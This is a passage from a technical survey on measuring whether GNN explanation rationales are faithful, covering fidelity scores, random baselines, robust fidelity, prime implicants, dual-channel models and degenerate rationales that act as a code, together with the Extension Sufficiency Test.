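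GALA and SGR both need a helper that learns the shortcut rather than the real evidence. If the real evidence is easier to learn, SGR's frozen GNN will learn that instead, and SGR will push it out of the rationale. Yue, Liu and colleagues recognise this and recommend first testing a plain self-explaining model on data from a different distribution. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that shortcuts are a serious problem. But the first column of DIR's results shows that a large drop can happen with no false correlation at all, so the test could lead people to use SGR where it does harm.

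DIR's guarantee is also conditional, because its proof assumes that exactly one subgraph determines the label and makes the rest of the graph irrelevant. Wu and colleagues concede that real graphs may contain several such subgraphs. They would prefer to use the smallest, but finding it is too slow, so they fix the size of the rationale instead.

Some shortcuts lie in how motifs are connected rather than in a subgraph. Wu and colleagues describe graphs that each contain several motifs of a single type, with that type as the label. If houses are usually joined in a ring and cranes in a line, the arrangement is a shortcut. Cutting a ring of houses into two lines may destroy both the misleading pattern and part of the real evidence.

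### When the model uses the shortcut

Even a method that always found the invariant part of a graph would explain the label rather than an existing model's prediction. If a GNN already in use classifies molecules by their rings, a method that selects the nitro group may be right about the chemistry, but it would misrepresent how the GNN classifies molecules and hide the reliance on rings from an auditor.

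Replacing the GNN with a model like DIR may reduce the reliance on rings, but the new model's rationale explains its predictions only to the extent that its classifier is limited to the rationale. DIR's classifier receives only the selected subgraph, although the choice of subgraph can itself carry information. CAL gives its classifier the whole graph, FIG mixes the complement back in, and RGDA's node vectors already contain information from outside the rationale. Any of these could highlight the nitro group while its classifier still used the ring. Swapping complements after training can also help detect this, if the researcher checks whether the model's own prediction changes.

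## Measuring whether a rationale is faithful

A researcher can test whether a GNN relied on a nitro group by altering the molecule and running the GNN again. Of the two standard scores, one measures how far the GNN's output falls when the researcher keeps only the rationale, and the other measures how far it falls when the researcher removes the rationale.

### Keeping the rationale and removing it

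Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the GNN assigns to its original prediction, and let $R$ be the rationale. The scores are

$$\text{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus R)$$

where $G \setminus R$ is the graph without the rationale. As *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains, a low Fid⁻ means that the rationale is sufficient and a high Fid⁺ means that it is necessary. In an invented case, a GNN gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.92 on the whole molecule, 0.88 on the rationale alone and 0.35 on the rest. Fid⁻ is then 0.04 and Fid⁺ is 0.57.

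The label form of these scores records only whether the predicted class changes. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as the percentage of graphs whose predicted class stays the same when only the rationale is kept, and the percentage whose predicted class changes when the rationale is removed. The invented rationale passes both tests. It would still pass the removal test if the rest of the molecule scored 0.49 but would fail if the rest scored 0.51, even though Fid⁺ would differ by only 0.02 between the two cases.

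The pass rates for the two tests give a lower bound on the share of rationales that pass both, but not the exact share. GNNExplainer's rationales preserved the prediction in 97% of Tan and colleagues' molecules, and removing them changed it in 72%. At most 3% + 28% = 31% of the rationales failed at least one test, so at least 69% passed both, and exactly 69% if none failed both. For CF-GNNExplainer, with rates of 7% and 96%, the lower bound is only 3%. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same bound, the sum of the two probabilities minus 1, as the quantity its explainer maximises.

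### Random rationales as a baseline

A Fid⁺ of 0.57 is hard to interpret alone, because deleting any bonds might lower the GNN's output. Suppose random subgraphs of the same size have an average Fid⁻ of 0.10 and Fid⁺ of 0.40. The rationale then beats them by only 0.06 and 0.17, and deleting the same number of bonds anywhere would produce most of the fall in probability.

Christiansen and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 for several self-explaining GNNs. Besides GISST, they tested ProtGNN and PIGNN, which classify a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes that represent typical training examples or parts of them. PIGNN has two versions, P and T, with different prototype layers. The table gives some of the results, with the score for random subgraphs in brackets. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

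| Dataset | Model | Fid⁻ (lower is better) | Fid⁺ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.16 (0.20) |
| BBBP | PIGNN, version P | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.22) |
| BBBP | PIGNN, version T | 0.14 (0.22) | 0.30 (0.27) |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.14 (0.23) | 0.21 (0.20) |
| BA-2Motifs | GISST | 0.14 (0.32) | 0.51 (0.52) |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN, version P | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.01 (0.50) |
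| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN, version T | 0.21 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.56) |

Across all four datasets, the models' rationales had a better Fid⁻ than random subgraphs in 11 of 14 comparisons. They had a better Fid⁺ in only seven, and by more than 0.10 in only three. Many of the smaller differences may be noise, since there were only five runs and some standard deviations were above 0.2. One clear failure was version P of PIGNN on BA-2Motifs. It classified the graphs perfectly, but its evidence must have been mostly outside the rationale, because removing the rationale almost never affected whether it was right, while removing a random subgraph did so half the time.

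Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype models may be faithful to their prototypes, and that the error arises when the models translate a prototype into nodes and edges. Wherever the error arises, a reader who sees only the nodes and edges is misled.

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a benchmark with a score called pertinence, which compares an explainer's ranking of edges with random orders. They delete edges one at a time, starting with the one the explainer scores highest, then do the same in random orders. Deletion stops when the prediction changes or after 100 edges. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order gives a lower output than a random order. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for the explainer and 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.35 for a random order, the pertinence is 0.75, because the tie at the third step counts against the explainer.

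| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Both are older and simpler than GNNExplainer, whose edge scores were close to chance. GNNExplainer's scores for node features were much better, at 0.90 in node classification. Ties pull GraphMask's score below 0.5, so its figures don't prove that it is worse than random. The benchmark has no whole-graph classification and leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX, so it can't show which explainer is best for molecules.

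### Robust fidelity: removing fewer edges

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) alter less of the graph to address the problem of unfamiliar graphs, which a random baseline doesn't solve. Their version of Fid⁺ deletes each edge of the rationale with probability $\alpha_1$. Their Fid⁻ keeps the whole rationale and keeps each edge outside it with probability $\alpha_2$. They average each score over 50 random samples, with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$.

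The ordinary scores are the special case $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, nothing changes and every rationale scores zero. Smaller changes therefore keep the graphs more realistic but also shrink the measured effect. Suppose the example rationale has three bonds, and losing any of them lowers the GNN's output by 0.57, from 0.92 to 0.35. At $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, all three survive in 73% of samples and the output drops in only the other 27%, so robust Fid⁺ is $0.27 \times 0.57$, or 0.15. That score is comparable only with others that use the same $\alpha_1$.

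Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on graphs with a known motif. They made progressively worse rationales by removing up to 90% of the motif's edges and adding varying numbers of irrelevant edges, then measured the rank correlation between each score and the rationale's distance from the motif. For Fid⁺, the ideal correlation is −1. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is another type of GNN.

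| Dataset | GCN, Fid⁺ | GCN, robust Fid⁺ | GIN, Fid⁺ | GIN, robust Fid⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust Fid⁺ ranked the rationales almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while ordinary Fid⁺ was often close to useless. In the eighth, Tree-Grid with GIN, both scores ranked them backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task.

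This is good evidence that robust fidelity falls as a rationale loses motif edges. But Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges fixed when calculating each correlation, so the test doesn't show whether the score penalises unnecessary edges. The test also treats the motif as the correct rationale, which assumes that the GNN uses it.

### Suf and Nec: one formula for many scores

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that seven existing scores are versions of two formulas:

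$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big] \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

Here $d$ measures how much the GNN's output differs between the original graph and an altered graph $G'$. Graphs drawn from $p_R$ keep the rationale and change the complement, while those drawn from $p_C$ do the reverse. Choosing a score means choosing $d$ and the two distributions.

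A low Suf is good, so Azzolin, Longa and colleagues convert the scores to $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and $1 - e^{-\text{Nec}}$ so that higher is better for both. They define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two. When $d$ is the difference in probability, the invented rationale gets 0.96 for sufficiency, 0.43 for necessity and 0.60 for faithfulness, compared with about 0.48 for the random subgraphs.

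When $d$ is a difference in probability, it can't exceed 1, so necessity can't exceed 0.63, faithfulness can't exceed 0.77, and sufficiency can't fall below 0.37. A faithfulness of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a rationale is 60% of the way from useless to perfect. Other choices of $d$ have other limits.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that, for some GNNs and graphs, changing only $p_R$ or $p_C$ can shift a score by the full range of $d$. They also compared three models on Motif2, a synthetic dataset. LECI, a model built for unfamiliar data, had higher sufficiency than GSAT (81% vs. 78%) when the altered graphs included complements swapped in from other graphs. GSAT scored higher (84% vs. 82%) when the only change was to delete a fixed number of complement edges. These gaps are no bigger than the standard deviations, so the reversal could be noise. GSAT's rise from 78% to 84% is less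 likely to be noise, since the standard deviations were 1 and 2 points.

A bank required to certify its explanations could choose the settings that give the best faithfulness score, so users need to know which settings it used.

### Replacing information instead of deleting it

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explainers, replaces the features outside the rationale with random values drawn from the whole dataset, instead of deleting part of the graph. The score is the share of draws in which the prediction stays the same. Each replacement value is realistic, although their combination may not be.

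The noise that *NICE* mixes into messages is another kind of replacement. For an edge with score $\rho$ and message $m$, the altered message is

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, which has the same length as $m$. The square roots keep the expected squared length constant.

*NICE* compares noise with masking on two ring-related molecule tasks, using either the marked rationale or a random one of the same size. The table shows the normalised fall in the original prediction.

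| Task and method | Marked rationale kept | Random rationale kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count, masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count, noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max, masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max, noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Noise disturbs the GNN much less than masking does, which supports the claim that masking itself causes damage. But a test of faithfulness also has to separate good rationales from random ones, and with noise, a random rationale preserved the prediction about as well as the marked one. Perhaps the GNN doesn't rely on the marked bonds, or perhaps each atom's own features, which the noise leaves intact, are nearly enough to make the prediction. Masking didn't clearly separate the two rationales either, given standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.18. These results make noise a promising way to search for rationales, but they don't yet establish it as a way to score them.

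### Size and cut-off

Large rationales have an advantage in most of these tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale containing the whole graph gets the best possible scores, and that robust fidelity doesn't fix this.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that Fid⁺, its robust version and the label form of necessity do not change when irrelevant edges are added to a rationale. In their example, a one-layer GNN classifies the first node in a chain, so only the first edge can affect the prediction. A rationale with just that edge gets the same Fid⁺ as one with the whole chain, because deleting either cuts the first node off from its neighbour.

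Nec is computed by deleting a fixed number of edges from the rationale, whatever its size. Suppose the GNN uses only the three bonds of a nitro group. If the rationale is those three bonds, deleting one at random always damages the group. If the rationale also includes six ring bonds, deleting one damages the group only a third of the time, so Nec is lower. Robust Fid⁺ deletes each edge with a set probability, and at 0.3 it would damage the group in 66% of samples in both cases.

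The fixed number is a share of the average graph size in the dataset. Making it proportional to the rationale's size would bring back the original problem, while using each graph's size would let the complement affect the score. With a 10% share, for example, a two-edge rationale with one relevant edge would lose that edge half the time in a graph of 10 edges, but always in a graph of 20.

On Motif2, enlarging GSAT's rationales from 30% to 90% of the edges lowered Nec from 54% to 34%, while robust Fid⁺ rose slightly from 18% to 21%. Nec therefore penalises adding unnecessary edges, as intended. But the experiment deleted 30% of the average graph's edge count, which would be nearly all of a 30% rationale. Deleting that much of the rationale again produces the unfamiliar graphs that robust fidelity is meant to avoid.

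For soft masks, the size of the rationale depends on where the researcher cuts off the scores. Rathee and colleagues calculate fidelity for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and report the average. This works for long texts, but nitrobenzene has only nine bonds, so 1%, 5% and 10% are each less than one bond and the result depends on rounding.

Reporting results separately for several rationale sizes is more informative than averaging them. In GNNX-Bench, Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, sufficiency didn't always rise as rationales grew. The effect of an edge depends on which others are present, so adding one can make the prediction worse. In *NICE*, the method's lead in fidelity was largest for small rationales and shrank as all the explainers kept more edges.

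### Retraining without the rationale

Retraining is another way to avoid testing a GNN on unfamiliar graphs. Kosan and colleagues trained one new GNN on rationales alone and another on the graphs with their rationales removed, then divided each new GNN's accuracy by the original GNN's.

The GNNs trained on rationales couldn't fully match the original GNN's performance, while those trained without the rationales often did about as well as the original. Necessity was also low when the rationales were removed from the original GNN's input without retraining it. The paper concludes that explainers capture only some of the signals in the data.

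Retraining a GNN on graphs with the rationale removed tests the data more than the original GNN. If nitro groups and rings both predict the label, a GNN retrained on molecules with their nitro groups removed can learn to use rings, even if the original GNN ignored them. The retrained model's success doesn't show that the nitro group is an unfaithful rationale for the original.

Kosan and colleagues also compared rationales for different types of GNN. On the 4,337-molecule mutagenicity set, GNNExplainer's rationales for a GCN had an overlap of 0.42 to 0.43 with its rationales for each of three other types. Two runs of GNNExplainer on the same GNN had an overlap of only about 0.47, so most of the disagreement could come from the explainer rather than from the GNNs using different bonds.

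### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

A higher faithfulness score isn't always better. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call a rationale strictly faithful if changing it always changes the output and changing the rest of the graph never does. They prove that if an ordinary graph classifier is injective, meaning it never maps different inputs to the same output, its only strictly faithful rationale is the whole graph. For a node classifier with $L$ layers, it is everything within $L$ steps of the node being classified.

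In an injective GNN, deleting any edge changes the output at least slightly, so a strictly faithful rationale must include every edge. That is true whatever the GNN has learned, so such a rationale explains nothing. The theorem concerns changes in probability. A small rationale can still pass a test that only checks the predicted class, because a tiny change in probability rarely changes the class. For ordinary GNNs, the realistic aim is a small rationale that is faithful enough.

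Self-explaining GNNs can escape this result if their classifier receives only the rationale. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues list four ways to limit leaks from the complement:

- give irrelevant edges a score of exactly zero;
- pool only the nodes in the rationale;
- give the classifier the original node features instead of the extractor's vectors;
- avoid operations that mix information from distant nodes.

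None of the five models examined had all four features by default. Adding the missing features had mixed results. Pooling only the rationale improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons. Exact zeros raised the faithfulness of RAGE, another self-explaining GNN, from 33% to 46% on BBBP without reducing its accuracy. In GSAT, the same change cut accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53% and faithfulness from 61% to 24%, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with gradients. Most of the changes lowered faithfulness on Graph-SST2, where no small part of the sentence graph is clearly sufficient for the prediction.

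The linear model that Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues added to self-explaining GNNs also improved faithfulness on a task that combined a motif with a rule about node features, in some settings almost tenfold. It made no clear difference on a task that needed only the motif.

Closing the leaks, so that the classifier receives only the rationale, still doesn't guarantee sufficiency. Changing the complement can make the extractor select a different rationale, which can change the prediction. A related property, self-consistency, is whether the extractor selects the same rationale again when given only that rationale. A high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful either. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that most of these scores can fail to detect rationales unrelated to how the model inferred the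 label, and propose the Extension Sufficiency Test in response.

Sufficiency also matters for models designed to ignore shortcuts. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that even if the extractor always finds exactly the part that determines the label, the predictions can still depend on the shortcut unless that part is strictly sufficient for the model. They bound the difference in the average probability of the true label between familiar and unfamiliar data:

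$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{id}}[p(y \mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}[p(y \mid G)]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[k_1\lambda_{\text{topo}} + k_2\lambda_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big]$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{topo}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{feat}}$ measure how far the selected edges and features are from the right ones, and $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ is the Suf score. All three are summed over both kinds of data. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure how sensitive the model is to small changes. Researchers studying shortcuts usually try to reduce the first term and neglect the last. For three models on three synthetic datasets, the difference in probability correlated at −0.83 with a combined measure of faithfulness and correct selection, but these nine points can't show how much of that correlation comes from faithfulness.

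### Comparison with known rationales

When a dataset has marked rationales, researchers can skip these tests and directly measure how well an explainer agrees with the marks. Suppose a molecule has nine bonds, three of them marked, and an explainer ranks the marked ones first, second and fifth. There are 18 pairs of one marked and one unmarked bond, and the marked bond ranks higher in 16 of them, so the AUC (also called AUROC) is 16/18, or 0.89. Precision is the share of selected bonds that are marked, which is two-thirds for the top three and 60% for the top five.

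Unlike the AUC, precision depends heavily on a cut-off. The experiments in *NICE* keep the top 30% of edges in every molecule. On the Alkane-Carbonyl dataset, the method found 97.6% of the marked edges, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.3%, which implies a precision of about 16%. The marked groups in that dataset are much smaller than 30% of the molecule, so even a perfect ranking would have had a low F1 score.

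Random baselines matter here too. On Rings-Count, random selection had an F1 of 41%, which beat two gradient-based explainers at 38% and 39%.

These scores measure plausibility, because the GNN may not have used the marked edges, or may have used only some of them, such as the triangle in a BA-2Motifs house. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents a generator of synthetic graphs with known rationales, designed to avoid such pitfalls. Someone still has to check that the GNN uses the known rationale. Zheng and colleagues found that the AUC ranked their damaged rationales perfectly and took this as support for using the AUC, but both the AUC and the standard they compared it with measure closeness to the same motif.

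Rathee and colleagues partly close this gap. They take nodes that a GNN misclassifies, add decoy edges from them to training nodes with the correct label, and retrain the GNN. If the GNN now classifies a node correctly, that is evidence that it uses the decoys, so a faithful explainer should select them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because retraining alone can change some predictions, but it is better than assuming that the GNN learned a planted motif.

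### What a reported score should state

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the following:

- results for both sufficiency and necessity, with the form (probability or label) and whether they refer to the predicted or the true class;
- the size of the rationale and the rule for cutting off soft scores, preferably with results at several sizes;
- what the test deletes or replaces, with what probability and over how many random draws, and whether a self-explaining GNN runs its extractor again on the altered graph;
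- the same scores for random rationales of the same size;
- the GNN's accuracy, and the spread of the scores across graphs and training runs.

A minimal report for the invented molecule might read, "We scored the top three of nine bonds using the probability of the predicted class. Fid⁻ was 0.04 when we deleted all other bonds, and Fid⁺ was 0.57 when we deleted the top three. For 100 random sets of three bonds, the averages were 0.10 for Fid⁻ and 0.40 for Fid⁺." A paper would add the accuracy and the spread over its test set.

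## Small rationales that hide what the model used

The penalties in GSAT and SMGNN favour the smallest rationale that still leads to the right label. A small rationale is easy to read, but it can leave out most of what the model used. It can even consist entirely of nodes that have nothing to do with the label, while the model is almost perfectly accurate.

### Trivial explanations and prime implicants

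Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues compare two kinds of minimal rationale. For a classifier $f$ and a graph $G$, a rationale $R$ is a trivial explanation if $f(R) = f(G)$ and no smaller part of $G$ gives the same prediction. (In the published version of their paper, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues call this a minimal explanation.) A prime implicant has to pass a harder test. The prediction must stay the same however much of the complement someone adds back:

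$$f(R') = f(G) \quad \text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

A prime implicant also contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of $R$ passes the same test.

The earlier example of a triangle, with nodes 1, 2 and 3, shows the difference. One classifier labels the triangle positive because it has an edge, and another does so because it has no isolated node.

| Classifier | Trivial explanations | Prime implicants |
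|---|---|---|
| any edge | any one edge | any one edge |
| no isolated node | any one edge | any two edges |

The edge 1–2 alone is enough for either classifier, but adding node 3 without its edges changes the second classifier's prediction to negative. Two edges include all three nodes, so adding the third edge can't change the prediction. The prime implicants therefore show that the classifiers use different rules.

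Rationales for negative predictions can be stranger. In a graph with three nodes and a single edge, 1–2, node 3 is isolated, so the second classifier outputs "negative". Node 3 is the rationale a reader would expect, and it is the only prime implicant. But node 1 or node 2 alone is an equally good trivial explanation, because any node is isolated when it is the whole graph, even though neither is isolated in the original graph.

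Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that these two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph where their predictions agree, so collecting more rationales adds no information.

The two kinds of rationale coincide when a classifier correctly detects a motif, because adding edges to a graph that contains a house motif can't remove the house. This covers many of the tasks researchers use to test explainers, but not graphs without the motif. If a molecule has no nitro group, none of its subgraphs has one either, so any single atom is both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant of "no nitro group".

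Prime implicants aren't a practical replacement in general. For the rule about isolated nodes, a graph with 100 nodes needs a rationale of at least 50 edges. Checking a candidate also takes a lot of computation. If a rationale keeps 5 of 30 edges, there are $2^{25}$ ways to add back any subset of the other 25, or about 34 million graphs to test.

### Dual-channel GNNs

For rules about counts, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues recommend not relying on a subgraph at all. Their dual-channel GNN is the self-explaining GNN with an added linear model described earlier. Its prediction is

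$$\hat{y} = \text{aggr}\Big(f(G),\ \sigma\big(W \textstyle\sum_u x_u\big)\Big)$$

where $f$ is the self-explaining GNN, $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$ and $W$ holds the linear model's weights. If the features mark each node's colour, the sum is just the number of nodes of each colour. The function aggr is a small network that learns how much to rely on each channel.

That network could make the linear rule unreadable by using the channel's exact confidence instead of its yes-or-no answer. To prevent this, training gradually pushes each channel's output towards 0 or 1. In one test, a graph was positive if it contained a certain cycle and at least two red nodes. With this adjustment, the linear channel learned an average threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which amounts to "at least two", with a standard deviation of 0.17. Without it, the average was 0.17 and the standard deviation was 1.47.

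In one run, the linear channel's weight for a red node was 0.89 and its constant was −1.3. The sum becomes positive above 1.46 red nodes, so a reader can recover the rule from the weights. SMGNN alone gave high scores to the cycle but not to the red nodes, so its explanation left out half of the rule. The table gives accuracy on this task in per cent.

| Model | Familiar graphs | Larger graphs | Different random structure |
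|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 99 | 81 | 87 |
| GSAT with linear channel | 100 | 87 | 86 |
| SMGNN | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| SMGNN with linear channel | 100 | 93 | 98 |

The linear channel clearly helped SMGNN. With the linear channel, GSAT's results on unfamiliar graphs varied by 12 or 13 points between runs, so the small differences there mean little. Switching off either channel cut accuracy to between 50% and 60%, so the combined models needed both.

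The AIDS dataset, a set of compounds labelled by activity against HIV, gives a real example of a rule that no subgraph shows well. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues added a constant feature to every atom so that the linear channel could count atoms, and strengthened the penalties. In most runs the model then relied on the linear channel and learned a rule close to "at most 12 to 14 atoms". Its F1 score in those runs was 99%, compared with 68% to 70% for the self-explaining GNNs alone. The gap exaggerates the benefit, because the same GNNs scored 97% under ordinary penalties, though their rationales then didn't show that counting atoms was enough.

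On MUTAG, BBBP and MNIST-75sp, nearly every run left the linear channel unused, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. For those tasks, the subgraph is still the only explanation a reader has.

### A rationale that works as a code

The argument that self-explaining GNNs aim for trivial explanations assumes that the classifier would give the true label for any graph, including a bare rationale. Under that assumption, the rationale has to contain something that fits the label. In practice, the classifier trains only on what the extractor passes to it, so training can turn the rationale into a code, with a different node standing for each class.

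Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built a dataset to show this. Each of its 5,000 graphs has up to 100 red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no edges. A graph is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so their presence can't help to predict the label. Yet the following model is always right:

$$e(G) = \begin{cases}\text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue}\\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red}\end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases}\text{negative} & \text{if } R \text{ is green}\\ \text{positive} & \text{if } R \text{ is violet}\end{cases}$$

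For any other input, the classifier $g$ gives both classes a probability of 0.5.

Suppose an invented graph has five blue nodes, three red nodes and one violet node. The extractor compares the blue and red counts, finds more blue nodes and selects the violet node as the rationale. The classifier receives only the violet node and outputs "positive". The extractor has already inferred the label from the counts, and the violet node only conveys it to the classifier. A chemist or auditor reading the rationale would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, which is false of both the data and the model.

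This rationale is degenerate because it signals the label to the classifier but omits the evidence from which the extractor inferred the label. The usual objective can't detect this. If the two classes are equally common, the selected node determines the label and so carries one bit of information about it, the most any rationale could carry.

The other kinds of minimal rationale differ on this graph. A single blue node is a trivial explanation, because one blue node outnumbers zero red ones. Only the prime implicant, which is any four of the five blue nodes, gives the reader an idea of the count. Four are enough because the graph has only three red nodes, and adding them all back can't change the majority.

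### What Theorem 1 proves

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that the same trick is an optimal solution for five self-explaining GNNs: GSAT, LRI (a version of GSAT for geometric data), CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. Their first theorem has four conditions:

- the graph fully determines its label, $y = \phi(G)$;
- the extractor is hard, so each score is either 1 or the model's resting value;
- the rationale contains at least one node;
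- every graph contains an anchor set, a group of single nodes $z_y$, one for each class.

There is then an extractor $e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}$ and a classifier $g(z_y) = y$ that together reach the lowest possible true risk, which is the training loss, including penalties, averaged over the whole data distribution.

In the proof, the predictions are always right and fully confident, so the cross-entropy is zero. SMGNN's size penalty is the lowest possible for a non-empty rationale. In GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin, the penalty is again $\log(1/r)$ for each selected node, where $r$ is the resting score. With $r = 0.3$, the value GSAT used on the coloured nodes, the violet node adds 1.2 nats. A rationale with all eight red and blue nodes would show the reader everything relevant but add 9.6 nats.

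CAL also allows the code, even though it has no size penalty. Its complement vector can be zero for every graph, so the complement's predictions are uniform and swapping complements changes nothing. All three of CAL's losses then reach their minimum. More generally, swapping complements doesn't expose a code, because the classifier outputs "positive" for a violet node whatever is attached to it.

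The theorem proves that one optimal solution produces degenerate rationales, but not that such rationales are common. Other solutions may have the same loss, and gradient descent may find one of those or stop at a worse one. The extractor must also be able to infer the label by itself for a code to emerge.

The theorem can be extended to a case closer to real data, in which the code can use subgraphs instead of single nodes, and these needn't appear in every graph. Each graph must contain at least one subgraph from the list for its label, and no subgraph can be on two lists. If the subgraphs in the code are no larger than the true explanation, the code's risk is no higher. Suppose carbon stood for one class of molecule and hydrogen for the other. Under GSAT's usual $r = 0.7$, selecting one carbon atom would add 0.36 nats to the penalty and selecting the three atoms of a nitro group would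 add 1.07, so the penalty would be lower for the uninformative carbon atom.

The theorem doesn't cover DIR and SUNNY-GNN because they keep a fixed share of the graph, though DIR can still end up using a code if that share is small enough. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues focus on graph classification but argue that the problem also affects predictions about single nodes. Azzolin and colleagues extend the claim to graph transformers in slides for a May 2026 talk.

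### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Most faithfulness scores change a graph in only one way, and a code can go undetected under any single kind of change. The table shows the results of several tests on the ideal colour model. The tests use two invented graphs, the positive graph with five blue and three red nodes and a negative graph with two blue and three red nodes.

| Test | Positive graph, violet rationale | Negative graph, green rationale |
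|---|---|---|
| Keep only the rationale (Fid⁻) | rejects | accepts |
| Remove the rationale (Fid⁺) | accepts | accepts |
| Delete edges outside the rationale (robust Fid⁻) | accepts | accepts |
| Swap in the complement of a graph with the same label (Suf) | accepts | accepts |
| Try every extension of the rationale | rejects | rejects |

With only the green node left, the red and blue counts tie at zero, so the model still predicts "negative" and the rationale passes Fid⁻. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of nodes of each colour, and a complement from another positive graph also has a blue majority. Removing the rationale does change the output, but only because the classifier depends on the code. A necessity test therefore counts the green node as important, and combining that test with Fid⁻ doesn't help.

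The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) considers every graph between the rationale and the original:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\ g(e(G'))\big)$$

where $d$ measures the change in the model's output. The extractor runs again on each altered graph, and the score is the largest change found, not the average. In the negative graph, one extension keeps the green and violet nodes and a single blue node. Blue now outnumbers red, the prediction becomes "positive", and the test rejects the green node.

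If EST tried every extension, it would accept all prime implicants and reject any trivial explanation that isn't one. In practice, it samples extensions by keeping each node outside the rationale with a 50% chance, then doing the same for each remaining edge outside it. It draws at most a fixed number of samples, 50 in the main experiments.

Sampling works well on the positive graph with five blue and three red nodes. A single draw has a 36% chance of removing the blue majority, so 50 draws are almost certain to include one that does. With 40 blue nodes and 10 red, the chance per draw falls to about 1 in 84,000, and the test would nearly always accept the violet node. The violet node is equally unrelated to the evidence in both graphs, but the test is much more likely to reject it when the numbers of blue and red nodes are close.

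### Testing the metrics on known failures

Someone who controls a model's training can also train it to give degenerate rationales. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues used such models to check whether faithfulness metrics reject rationales known to be unrelated to the task. Besides the coloured nodes, they used three datasets. The unrelated rationales were background patches in the superpixel digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms in the 4,337-molecule mutagenicity set, and punctuation in a version of Graph-SST2 where every sentence has exactly one comma and one full stop, added as isolated nodes.

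The table gives the percentage of rationales each metric rejected for SMGNN. Higher is better because a good metric should reject them all.

| Dataset | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ | Suf | Robust Fid⁻ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| MNIST superpixels | 88 | 58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 59 | 5 | 99 | 72 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 44 | 14 | 4 | 54 |

EST had the highest rejection rate in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and was within five points of the highest in the other five. Every other metric did badly on at least one combination. Two metrics that delete edges from the rationale couldn't run on the coloured nodes or the sentences, because the rationales planted there had no edges.

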